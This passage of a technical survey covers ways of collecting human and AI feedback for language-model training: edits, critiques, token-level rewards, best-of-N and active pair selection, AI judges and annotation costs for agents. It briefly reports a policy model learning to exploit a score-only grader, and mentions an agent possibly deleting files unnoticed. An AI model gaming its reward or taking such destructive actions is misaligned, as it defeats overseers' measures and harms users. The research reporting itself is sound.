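### What an edit adds to a comparison

Suppose an annotator compares a note about the water supply that gives the time only as "this week" with a four-paragraph draft that gives the day and the hours, and prefers the longer one. We can't tell from the choice whether the annotator preferred it for the day, the hours or the length, and DPO will make all of them more likely. If the annotator instead replaces "this week" with "on Tuesday from 9 to 11", the two versions differ only in the phrase that matters.

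This makes the DPO loss more precise. The two versions begin with the same tokens, so the terms for those tokens cancel:

$$\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)=\sum_{t\ge k}\log\rho(y_{w,t})-\sum_{t\ge k}\log\rho(y_{l,t})$$

Here $k$ is the position of the first changed token, and $\rho(y_{w,t})$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for token $t$ of the winner, given the tokens before it. Nothing before the correction affects the loss, and the unchanged words after it usually contribute little because only their context differs.

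An annotator who points to one faulty phrase among 32 conveys up to five bits of information, while a comparison conveys at most one. Pointing to the fault conveys less when the fault is easy to predict.

An edit also guarantees that the preferred text improves on the original. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) point out in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that two drafts may be equally poor, in which case forcing annotators to choose between them does little good. But an edit stays close to the original. Someone who corrects a badly planned answer sentence by sentence will rarely arrive at a better plan, whereas a comparison can rank two answers that have nothing in common.

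### Imitating an edit or comparing it with the original

A team can use an edited text as a demonstration, as participants in the DITTO study did with drafts from GPT-4, or it can run DPO on the original and the edit. Misra and colleagues proved that these two uses of the same edits have different guarantees. With $n$ edits, their bound on how far SFT falls short of the best model is of the order

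$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+(1-\gamma)\,D$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from, and $D$ is the distance between the starting model and the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest probability that a user turns an answer into the best possible one in a single edit is $\gamma$.

More edits shrink the first term but not the second, which reflects users who stop editing halfway. If $\gamma$ is 0.6, copying the edited texts may leave up to 40% of the original distance, even with unlimited edits. The bound for DPO has no such floor, because a half-finished correction is still better than the original. However, DPO can need many more edits if the collected pairs contain little information about the answers the trained model might give.

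The theory therefore suggests that if users edit lazily, SFT may do better with few edits and DPO with many. It doesn't prove that this happens, because both results are upper bounds. It also assumes that users tend to move a text towards what the best model would write.

Misra and colleagues tested the two methods with a language model acting as the user. A thorough user applied every item on a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "bullet points", and a lazy user applied a random few. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much a thorough user still changed in 200 new outputs. The figures below are the amount of editing divided by the length of the output, so lower is better.

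| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, lazy editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, lazy editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT barely helped with summaries when the editors were lazy, as the theory predicts. But when the editors were thorough, DPO made summaries worse than no training did, which the theory doesn't predict. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the losses worked far better for summaries but didn't work at all for emails with lazy editors. Each column uses a single amount of data, so the table can't show whether the ranking of SFT and DPO changes as the number of edits grows.

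### A critic and an editor

*HelpSteer3* is a collection of human critiques and edits from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people critiqued each of about 82,000 answers, beginning with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". For each answer, the researchers kept the three critiques whose verdicts were closest to each other and sent them to a separate group of editors. They left out answers that most annotators found perfect, which needed no editing, and those that most found unhelpful, which needed rewriting from scratch.

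Editors also summarised their changes. A language model checked these summaries against the critiques, and the researchers dropped any critique that the editor seemed to have ignored. They ended up with edits of 14,461 answers. Each edit took the work of at least four people, so collecting edits this way is expensive.

The model that writes critiques and the model that edits answers based on them both started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critiques identified clear faults.

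Copying gives a low loss because human editors keep most of the text. The model also always wrote the most likely next word, which may have made the problem worse. Suppose a typical editor rewords five phrases in a 400-word answer, but different editors would choose different phrases. The original word is then the most likely one at almost every position, so the model could return the whole answer unchanged even if it had learned the editors' habits perfectly.

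More edits of the same type would probably not have helped, since they too would preserve most of the text. The researchers used comparisons instead. Some early editors had ignored the critiques and followed their own opinions, and other editors had later redone their work, which left 3,274 answers with both a good edit and a bad one. The researchers paired each good edit with the bad edit and with the original answer, trained a reward model on the pairs, and used it for reinforcement learning.

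The copying stopped, but benchmark scores hardly changed. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, with a margin of error of about 1.5. On the easier AlpacaEval, it fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

The critiques helped only on difficult prompts. On AlpacaEval, an editing model trained without critiques scored 67.4, while the equivalent model with critiques scored 64.4. On Arena Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the model without critiques scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 for the model with critiques and 85.0 for unedited answers.

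The two models can also use more computation on a prompt by working on several drafts. With eight drafts and more critiques of each, the system scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts took a similar amount of computation and scored 88.5. In a small test of a version of this larger system, people preferred its answer to the ordinary one for 16 prompts, preferred the ordinary answer for 7, and rated the two about the same for 21, so its lead could be due to chance.

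### From a critique to rewards for individual words

Rewriting an answer is one way to use a critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, instead convert it into a reward for each token:

1. A person or a language model critiques an answer and marks the phrases that the critique praises or faults.
2. Each token $t$ in a praised phrase gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1, each token in a faulted phrase gets −1, and all others get 0.
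3. A reward model learns to write critiques and mark phrases in the same way.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model marks them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities token by token.

The basic update is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make a token more likely. If a critique of the residents' note praises the apology and faults "this week", training makes the apology more likely and "this week" less likely. A single low score for the whole note would have pushed against both. In practice, each token also gets some credit for the rewards of the tokens that follow it.

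The table compares Text2Grad with DPO, reinforcement learning on one score per answer, and SFT on revisions guided by critiques. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Task | DPO | One score per answer | SFT on revisions | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overlap with a reference | 0.224 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.291 |
| Programming, percentage of problems solved | 61.0 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 66.1 |
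| General questions, AlpacaEval score | 32.6 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 34.7 |

SFT on revisions also uses critiques, but it did slightly worse than using a single score in all three tasks. The benefit of critiques therefore depends heavily on the training method.

GPT-4o wrote most of the critiques, at roughly a tenth of a cent each. Human critiques gave nearly the same result on summaries (0.286 against 0.291), so paying people for this kind of critique may not be worthwhile, except perhaps where they have knowledge that the model lacks.

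This method has trouble with omissions because there is no phrase to mark. In one example from the paper, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Penalising those words doesn't teach the model to mention the fear. The reward model found 71% of the tokens marked as faulty in programs, but only 43% in summaries and 22% in answers to general questions.

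Critiques can also improve a model that judges answers. A judge that chooses between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, so rewarding correct verdicts alone can reinforce bad reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good judgement should cover and checks the judge's reasoning against them. For a correct verdict, the judge gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to

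$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of points it covers correctly, $u$ the number it misses, and $e$ the number it gets wrong. With three points covered, one missed and one wrong, $q$ is about 0.67. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasoning.

Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 comparisons and only the verdicts for another 48,000. Their judge did consistently better on seven benchmarks than judges trained on verdicts alone. A team may therefore need critiques for only a fraction of its comparisons. The one-in-five share came from an earlier dataset design, so it isn't necessarily the best.

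### A reward model from 1,000 expert edits

Chakrabarty and his co-authors trained reward models for good writing on 1,000 paragraphs that language models had drafted and trained writers had edited. Each edit provided a comparison between the two versions and a score from 1 to 10 for each. The best model, a small one trained on both the comparisons and the scores, picked the better text 74.3% of the time, averaged over five test sets, compared with 73.4% after training on the scores alone and 67.7% on the comparisons alone. OpenAI's o3, the strongest general-purpose model tested, reached 64.3%.

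The reward model's average accuracy combines very different results. The model was right 99.8% of the time when one text was by a person and the other by a machine, but it matched crowd workers' choices between chatbot answers only 51% of the time. In every training pair, the better text was the one a person had worked on, so the model may partly have learned to detect machine writing. That can't fully explain its accuracy, because it was also right on 67.3% of pairs in which people had written both texts.

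The same edits also served as demonstrations. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained language models to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them. They generated 20 edited versions of each new draft, used the reward model to remove any it scored below the draft, and had it choose the best of the rest. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random remaining version and the chosen version from 1 (best) to 3. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the chosen one. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the versions, so the edits seem to have been more useful for teaching a model to judge than for teaching it to edit.

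### Correcting one word and letting the model continue

An annotator who edits a long answer spends much of the time retyping text that the model could have written. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this. The annotator reads until the first wrong token and either picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely candidates or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the correction. In the residents' note, the annotator might replace "this" in "this week" with "on", and the model would probably continue with "Tuesday from 9 to 11", since the prompt contains those details.

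Each correction leaves behind an unfinished or faulty version, which the tool can pair with the final answer as a comparison. The tool also works on an agent's actions during a run.

Yang and colleagues compared the tool with full post-editing and with ranking four answers. Three annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts, each using all three methods on different prompts. A language model judged the quality of the final outputs, including the top-ranked answers.

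| | Token-level correction | Post-editing | Ranking four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 330 seconds | 681 seconds | 336 seconds |
| Mean time per prompt | 516 seconds | 711 seconds | 684 seconds |
| Share of quality contests won | 66.7% | 54.8% | 28.6% |
| Prompts with an acceptable output | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparisons obtained per prompt | 7.43 | 0.95 | 6 |

At the mean annotation times, an hour of work yields about 52 comparisons with token-level correction, 32 with ranking and 5 with post-editing. The counts for token-level correction and ranking overstate how much information those methods provide. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, but three of them imply the other three, and token-level correction mostly compares the same final answer with its own earlier versions.

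Token-level correction also kept the text close to what the model would have written. Yang and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probability. Corrected answers had almost the same perplexity as the model's own answers, while the perplexity of post-edited answers was 36% higher. This may make the corrected answers easier to learn from, but Yang and colleagues assessed the annotations rather than models trained on them.

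Token-level correction's time saving is more convincing than its quality gain. Each method took part in only 42 quality contests, and token-level correction won just five more than post-editing did. Human evaluators preferred its outputs to post-edited ones only 54.8% of the time. But the time saving over post-editing is smaller when measured by the mean (27%) than by the median (52%).

Yang and colleagues warn that they compared whole workflows, with each method running on different software, so the interface may explain part of the difference. But some of the saving seems to come from token-level correction itself. When a model makes a mistake early in an answer, it often repeats the mistake, and a post-editor has to find every instance. With token-level correction, fixing the first instance usually keeps the rest of the answer consistent with the fix.

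### Whether critiques and edits win only at small budgets

Critiques and edits carry more information per item than comparisons, which suggests they work better when the annotation budget is small. With a larger budget, comparisons could work better, because lazy editing and copying may cause errors that more critiques and edits wouldn't remove. Few experiments have varied the amount of data in a way that could test this.

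*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) comes closest to addressing this question. For each of up to 5,000 forum posts, the same annotator chose between two summaries, described the worst fault of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers trained models on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 posts. Using a reward model trained on the comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better at every size than SFT on revisions guided by the critiques. With 100 posts, SFT on the revisions was no better than SFT on the unrevised summaries.

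However, the reward model had a considerable advantage because it chose among 64 summaries from a model that could already follow instructions, whereas the SFT models started from the original GPT-3 and wrote one summary each. Choosing the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions did better still, so the models seem to have learned different things from the two formats. With 5,000 posts, human judges preferred the summaries chosen this way to human-written ones 50.8% of the time.

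Training on the revisions also worked slightly better than training on human demonstrations at every dataset size. With 5,000 posts, the model trained on revisions beat human summaries 31.3% of the time and the model trained on demonstrations 28.9%, a gap of about one standard error. The human critiques also explain only part of the improvement from revision. Judges preferred the model's revised summary to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had a critique, and 59.4% when it had none.

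*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) varied the number of critiques over a much wider range. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write short stories. A second copy of the Qwen model graded the stories during training and learned from the expert's critiques. Ye and Benton measured improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on about 150,000 of the expert's scores.

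| How the grader used the critiques | Critiques needed | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| In its prompt, as a marking guide | About 3,000 | 35% |
| Finetuning, small collection | About 7,500 | 80% |
| Finetuning, large collection | About 50,000 | 100% |

Putting critiques in the prompt helped little after the early rounds. Each marking guide drew on only about ten of the 3,000 critiques, and most were used to choose between guides and to check whether training had gone too far. Finetuning at first made the grader agree less with the expert, and it needed thousands of critiques to recover. The best way to use critiques may therefore shift from prompting to finetuning as the budget grows, though Ye and Benton did not run both methods on the same small collection.

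They also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the large collection. In every round, the story-writing model learned to exploit this grader within 200 training steps, while the grader trained on full critiques resisted exploitation for much longer. Critiques therefore kept their advantage over ratings at a large budget, contrary to the idea that they are useful only at small ones. Part of this advantage may come from the grader rather than the critiques, because the grader trained on critiques reasoned in writing before it gave a score.

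The results for critiques in the prompt did not carry over to a stronger model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan research experiments, a marking guide based on critiques recovered about 35% of the possible improvement, compared with 39% for an unaided grader. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, always used a language model as the expert, and did not test pairwise comparisons.

The evidence for a change of ranking is therefore weaker for critiques and edits than for demonstrations and comparisons. Theory suggests that the ranking of two ways of training on edits changes with the budget, but the 2023 experiment found no change in the ranking of critiques and comparisons from 100 to 5,000 items. None of these studies compared the formats at several budgets in minutes or dollars, which matters because a *HelpSteer3* edit took at least four people and a comparison can take one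 person two minutes. A team that already has edits can train on them as demonstrations, as comparisons or as both, and keep whichever model does best on new prompts.

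## Which comparisons to ask for, and who should answer them

A team that collects comparisons still has to decide which outputs to pair and whether a person needs to judge each pair, and both decisions can depend on the budget. Cheap judgements from language models also affect which feedback format is worth paying people for.

### The best of several drafts

In best-of-N data, the annotator picks the best of N drafts, and the team pairs it with either the worst draft or a random one of the others. Ordinary comparisons are the case where N is 2. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studied how N affects a reward model trained on such pairs.

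Their main analysis simplifies the set-up by using a new random draft as the loser, so the recorded loser is sometimes the better text. For one draft that is better than 90% of what the model writes and another that is better than 50%, their formulas give the following figures.

| N | How often the better of these two drafts wins when they form a pair | Share of all pairs in which both drafts are below average |
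|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 0.0008% |

A large N makes each pair more reliable, but it leaves almost no comparisons between two mediocre drafts, so the reward model has to guess their order. Pukdee and colleagues call the coverage of the pairs that matter in use "connectivity", written $\lambda_N$ here. It can shrink exponentially as N grows. Their bound on the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly combines both effects:

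$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\Big(\text{gap}\ge k+\frac{M}{N}\Big)-\frac{D\,C(n)}{N^2k^2\lambda_N}$$

The gap between two drafts is the logarithm of the ratio of their percentiles, about 0.59 for the pair above. The allowance for error, $k$, is whichever value gives the best bound. $C(n)$ shrinks as the number of training pairs $n$ grows, and $M$ and $D$ are constants.

The reward model loses accuracy on pairs whose gap is so small that an error of size $k$ can reverse their order, and a larger $N$ reduces this loss. The model also loses accuracy because it learns from limited data. Increasing $N$ has opposing effects on this second loss, since the growth in $N^2$ reduces it while the fall in $\lambda_N$ increases it.

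Experiments with synthetic data suggest that the best N falls as the data grow. Larger values of N did better when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. The bound doesn't show this effect, because $n$ scales the second term by the same factor at every N.

On real prompts, with a strong reward model as the judge, a larger N again helped when there were few pairs. Smaller values caught up as the number of pairs grew, but never did better. For example, 2,048 pairs with an N of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary comparisons.

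That probably doesn't save human work. Pukdee and colleagues say that an annotator can find the best of N drafts with about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 choices, almost four times as many as the ordinary comparisons, and the annotators would have to read twice as many drafts. A large N makes sense when people can pick a winner at a glance, as they can with images. For long texts, a team should probably keep all the choices it pays for instead of recording one pair per tournament.

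The mix of drafts also affects accuracy. In a test on safety data with an N of 4, adding low-scoring drafts improved accuracy most, while adding high-scoring ones hurt it substantially. The comparisons that matter for safety are between harmful and acceptable answers, and low-scoring drafts help the reward model tell them apart.

### Tournaments among a fixed set of outputs

A team that only needs to rank a fixed set of outputs can use earlier results to choose each new pair to compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways of doing this. They simulated 100 outputs with hidden values and noisy judges who sometimes declared a tie, then measured how closely each method's estimates tracked the hidden values.

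Their own method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds, like a Swiss chess tournament. After each round it updates its estimates and pairs outputs to maximise $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that one beats the other. This product is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one output has a 90% chance of winning. Borda–Copeland compares every output with every other and counts wins, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 outputs.

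In 100 simulations at budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain was the most accurate method over most of the range. Borda–Copeland clearly overtook it only beyond about 15,000 comparisons, enough to compare every pair three times. The usual approach of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat Swiss InfoGain.

This crossover is unusual because Swiss InfoGain runs out of informative pairs and stops after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, so a larger budget doesn't reduce its error any further. A team with money left could continue with other pairs. Few teams will reach the crossover anyway, because ranking 100 outputs with 15,000 comparisons would take 500 hours at two minutes per comparison.

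A practical drawback of Swiss InfoGain is that annotators must wait for the results of one round before starting the next. The simulation also provides little evidence about reward models, which must score outputs that nobody has compared.

### Close pairs or clear ones

Early work on language models also favored comparisons with uncertain outcomes. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write eight answers to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs. They used the model's own DPO rewards to predict the margin between the two answers in each pair. Training on the pairs with the smallest predicted margins worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest worked worst.

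They also varied when the labels were bought over three rounds of training. Spending most of the budget early gave a win rate of 13.5%, as judged by GPT-4, about the same as the 13.1% from spending it evenly. Saving most of it for the last round did worst, at 12.1%. These differences are small, so the case for labelling early is weak.

One theoretical reason to favour close pairs is that DPO makes its largest updates on pairs the model can't yet rank. The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is also based on near-ties. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, found that training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of cases. But they selected the pairs after labelling, so their method saves computing but doesn't reduce annotation. It also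 favours pairs where the label contradicts the model's prediction, and nobody can identify those pairs before paying for the labels.

Other experiments point the opposite way. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 answers per prompt and found that pairs with small margins performed poorly. The best pairs usually combined an answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean with another scoring two below. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers from 30 models and chose pairs with large predicted gaps. Their method matched or beat earlier ones with as little as one-sixth of the data.

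Part of the disagreement may arise because a small predicted margin can mean either that two answers are equally good or that the model hasn't learned to tell them apart. Only the second kind of pair is worth asking a person about, and the robot in Bıyık and colleagues' study chose its questions on that basis. Yang and colleagues used a reward model as the annotator, which answers consistently even when two drafts are nearly identical. People would often be guessing on such pairs, so the experiment probably overstates the value of close pairs for human annotation.

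The budget may also explain some of it. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) reports that, for ordinary labels, typical and unambiguous examples help most when there are few labels, while uncertain examples help most when there are many. Yang and colleagues started from a model already trained on 10,000 preference examples, so they may have been past the point where clear pairs help most. However, Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with large gaps worked best on average across datasets of several sizes, which a simple switch from clear to close pairs as the budget grows doesn't explain.

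Random pairs are a reasonable default until someone tests the switch directly. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) warns that selection methods designed for large budgets can do much worse than random choice at small ones, and that the boundary between small and large budgets differs between problems. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks uncertain prompts and then pairs with large margins. The method gave no consistent advantage over random pairs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent a 2-billion-parameter model from sometimes losing its general abilities during training. Because the method favours large margins, the result doesn't refute the 2024 finding about small margins.

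### What cheap AI labels change

A language model can judge a pair for a fraction of a cent, so almost any team can afford many comparisons. In the invented example with demonstrations at \$20 and human comparisons at \$2, suppose that AI comparisons cost a fifth of a cent. They are as informative per item as human ones, but the AI's systematic errors leave a floor of 0.08 instead of 0.02. AI comparisons then beat demonstrations at every budget and human comparisons at budgets up to about \$4,700. The original crossover at \$630 no longer matters, because the choice is now between AI and human comparisons. If the AI's floor were 0.05, human comparisons would be better only above about \$19,000.

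People are then most useful where the AI is wrong or lacks information it needs. For instance, no AI judge could have supplied the four ice cream invitations that taught a model one person's style. A team can also mix human and AI labels, but it then needs a way to decide who labels what.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method for choosing which comparisons go to people and which go to GPT-4. The researchers collected more than 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both crowd workers and GPT-4. They grouped the comparisons into types by features such as the length of the prompt and the similarity of the two answers. They then fitted a regression that predicts a reward model's benchmark score from the number of comparisons of each type that people label. The researchers can use the regression to estimate scores for many mixtures of human and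 GPT-4 labels without training a reward model on each.

The best mixture of human and AI labels beat the all-human dataset with only about 37% human labels, and other datasets showed similar patterns. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Simple prompts may not need a person, and the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. Fitting the regression required both kinds of label for the same items, so the method saves money only if what it learned from those items carries over to new data.

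*RLTHF* (2025) instead looks for likely mistakes in the AI's labels. It trains a reward model on those labels and ranks them by how strongly the reward model contradicts them. It automatically reverses the labels at the top of the ranking and sends the next group to people. This check could miss mistakes that the AI makes consistently, because the reward model would learn them too.

### A weak model that learns from 30% of the labels

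The AI annotator can also learn from the team's own human labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset and had it label the other 70%. They then trained a larger model on the small model's labels with DPO, giving each pair the weight

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w-s_l)-1$$

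where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the small model's scores for the winner and loser. A pair with equal scores gets no weight, and a pair whose scores differ by 3 gets a weight of about 0.91.

The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to an SFT-only model's answer. The small models had 125 million (OPT) and 500 million (Qwen) parameters.

| Dataset | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, 30% human labels | Qwen 7B, all human labels | Qwen 7B, 30% human labels |
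|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both together | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The 30% approach won in seven of the eight cases, even though the small models agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. Down-weighting uncertain pairs probably helped, since a noisy annotator is most often right about clear ones. This suggests having the AI label the clear pairs and people label the uncertain ones.

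The size of the gains is less certain. Each result comes from a single run, and no person judged the final answers. The SFT models also differed, because each was trained on the winners its own annotator chose, and a weaker starting model would be easier to improve on. And 30% of the combined harmlessness and helpfulness data is about 50,000 human comparisons, far more than most teams can afford.

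### Errors that more AI labels do not remove

Adding AI judges reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If $k$ judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation $c$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies, so buying better judges doesn't solve the problem.

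Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with the spread of human answers to three sets of questions about language. The panel came as close to the human distribution as 2.3 to 3.8 human answers per question would. Extrapolating to an unlimited panel raised this only to between 2.4 and 4.0, so adding more models would help very little, though a panel worth two or three people may still be a bargain.

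Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between them, so unlimited votes would count as at most 1.5 independent votes. Stronger models were less biased, but swapping the order of the two answers still reversed 12% to 15% of their verdicts, compared with 32% for a small model. Switching to a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that purpose-built judging models and general language models tended to err on the same items. The study could not establish how much of this overlap came from the judges and how much from disagreement among the human raters.

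Human labels can be wrong. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labels from AI alone matched trusted human labels on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. But people working alone did worse than AI labels with human curation, particularly on factual questions, where a model with search tools can check claims quickly. An AI judge may therefore have a lower error floor than people on factual questions, but a higher one on matters of taste.

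### Human labels for calibration

Having people label the items that look doubtful can miss errors that the AI makes with confidence. A team needs human labels on a random sample to find those errors. With 200 labels and agreement of about 75%, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 3 percentage points.

AI labels that agree closely with human labels can still be unreliable for comparing two systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference in about 37% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%. Using a subset of human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias brought the rate back to 5%. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a proof that no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the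 model it evaluates.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, worked out how to divide a budget in a related problem. Two AI models guess a value for every item, such as how polite a request is. The team can pay for the true value or, more cheaply, for a comparison of which guess is closer. The method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), uses an initial set of fully labelled items to estimate how much each option would reduce the uncertainty of the final estimate. It then chooses how to split the budget, and optionally which items get which label, to minimize that uncertainty.

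In the simpler version, which ignores the features of individual items, comparisons are worth buying if

$$\frac{\text{price of a true label}}{\text{price of a comparison}} > \frac{\text{information gained from a true label}}{\text{information gained from a comparison}}$$

If a true label adds eight times as much information as a comparison, comparisons are worth buying once a true label costs more than eight times as much. Whether to buy any comparisons therefore depends on the relative price, not the total budget. Some true labels are always necessary, because the uncertainty grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

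Dong and colleagues tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores, estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". They tried price ratios from 20 to 200. PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and they still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended.

The researchers derived the comparisons from the human scores, so the comparisons contained no errors. Real annotators would make some, which would make the comparisons less informative. PCAL also estimates a statistic rather than training a model, so its split doesn't necessarily apply to finetuning data. It needed 1,000 true labels to choose the split and then left them out of the final estimate. If a label costs 100 times as much as a comparison, those labels would cost as much as 100,000 comparisons, so the method suits a team that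 already has a labelled set from earlier work.

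## Feedback on agents that act over many steps

An agent that fixes a software bug or sets a table takes dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. The length of this sequence, or trajectory, affects how much annotator time every kind of feedback takes. A demonstration takes as long as the task, and a comparison requires reading or watching two trajectories. An outcome label, which is a single verdict on a whole trajectory, does not identify which step went wrong.

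### A 50-step task in minutes

Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of agent errors, needed about 20 minutes per trajectory for one set of tasks and 30 minutes for another that involved code. Reviewers of industrial workflows in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) took 8 to 12 minutes.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a person needs one minute to carry out a step and 24 seconds to read one. Reading all 50 steps then takes 20 minutes. Marking a step as right or wrong takes another 12 seconds. The agent's first 20 steps are sound, and it is about to go wrong on the 21st.

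| Feedback | Minutes | Items in ten hours | What the agent can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 50 | 12 | 50 good actions, all on the person's own path |
| Outcome label on one trajectory | 20 | 30 | One verdict |
| Comparison of two trajectories | 40 | 15 | One choice |
| Labels on every step of one trajectory | 30 | 20 | 50 verdicts on the agent's own actions |
| Takeover at the first error, to the end of the task | 38 | 16 | 30 good actions, starting where the agent went wrong |
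| Takeover for five steps, then stop | 13 | 46 | Five good actions, starting where the agent went wrong |

In the hypothetical project with short texts, a demonstration cost as much as 13 single-label comparisons. Here a demonstration costs only as much as 1.25 comparisons, so comparisons lose most of their price advantage. Comparisons keep more of that advantage if the annotator can judge by the finished product, as the GDPval professionals did, but then the annotator won't notice if the agent deleted someone's files along the way.

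Demonstrations can also be cheap when the tasks are ordinary. According to *Watch and Learn* (2025), the AgentNet collection of 22,000 computer tasks took six months and cost just over \$32,000, or about \$1.45 per task. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes its recording tool, which captures the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background while people work. They then review and edit the recording. Demonstrations made by steering a robot cost far more per hour of recording. *DemoFoundry* (2026) estimates \$2.42 for a 30-second demonstration, based on \$290 per usable hour.

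### Why imitation errors accumulate

A model trained on demonstrations learns what to do in the situations the demonstrator reached. One mistake can take it into a situation the demonstrator never reached, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this covariate shift.

Suppose that the agent leaves the familiar path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

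$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

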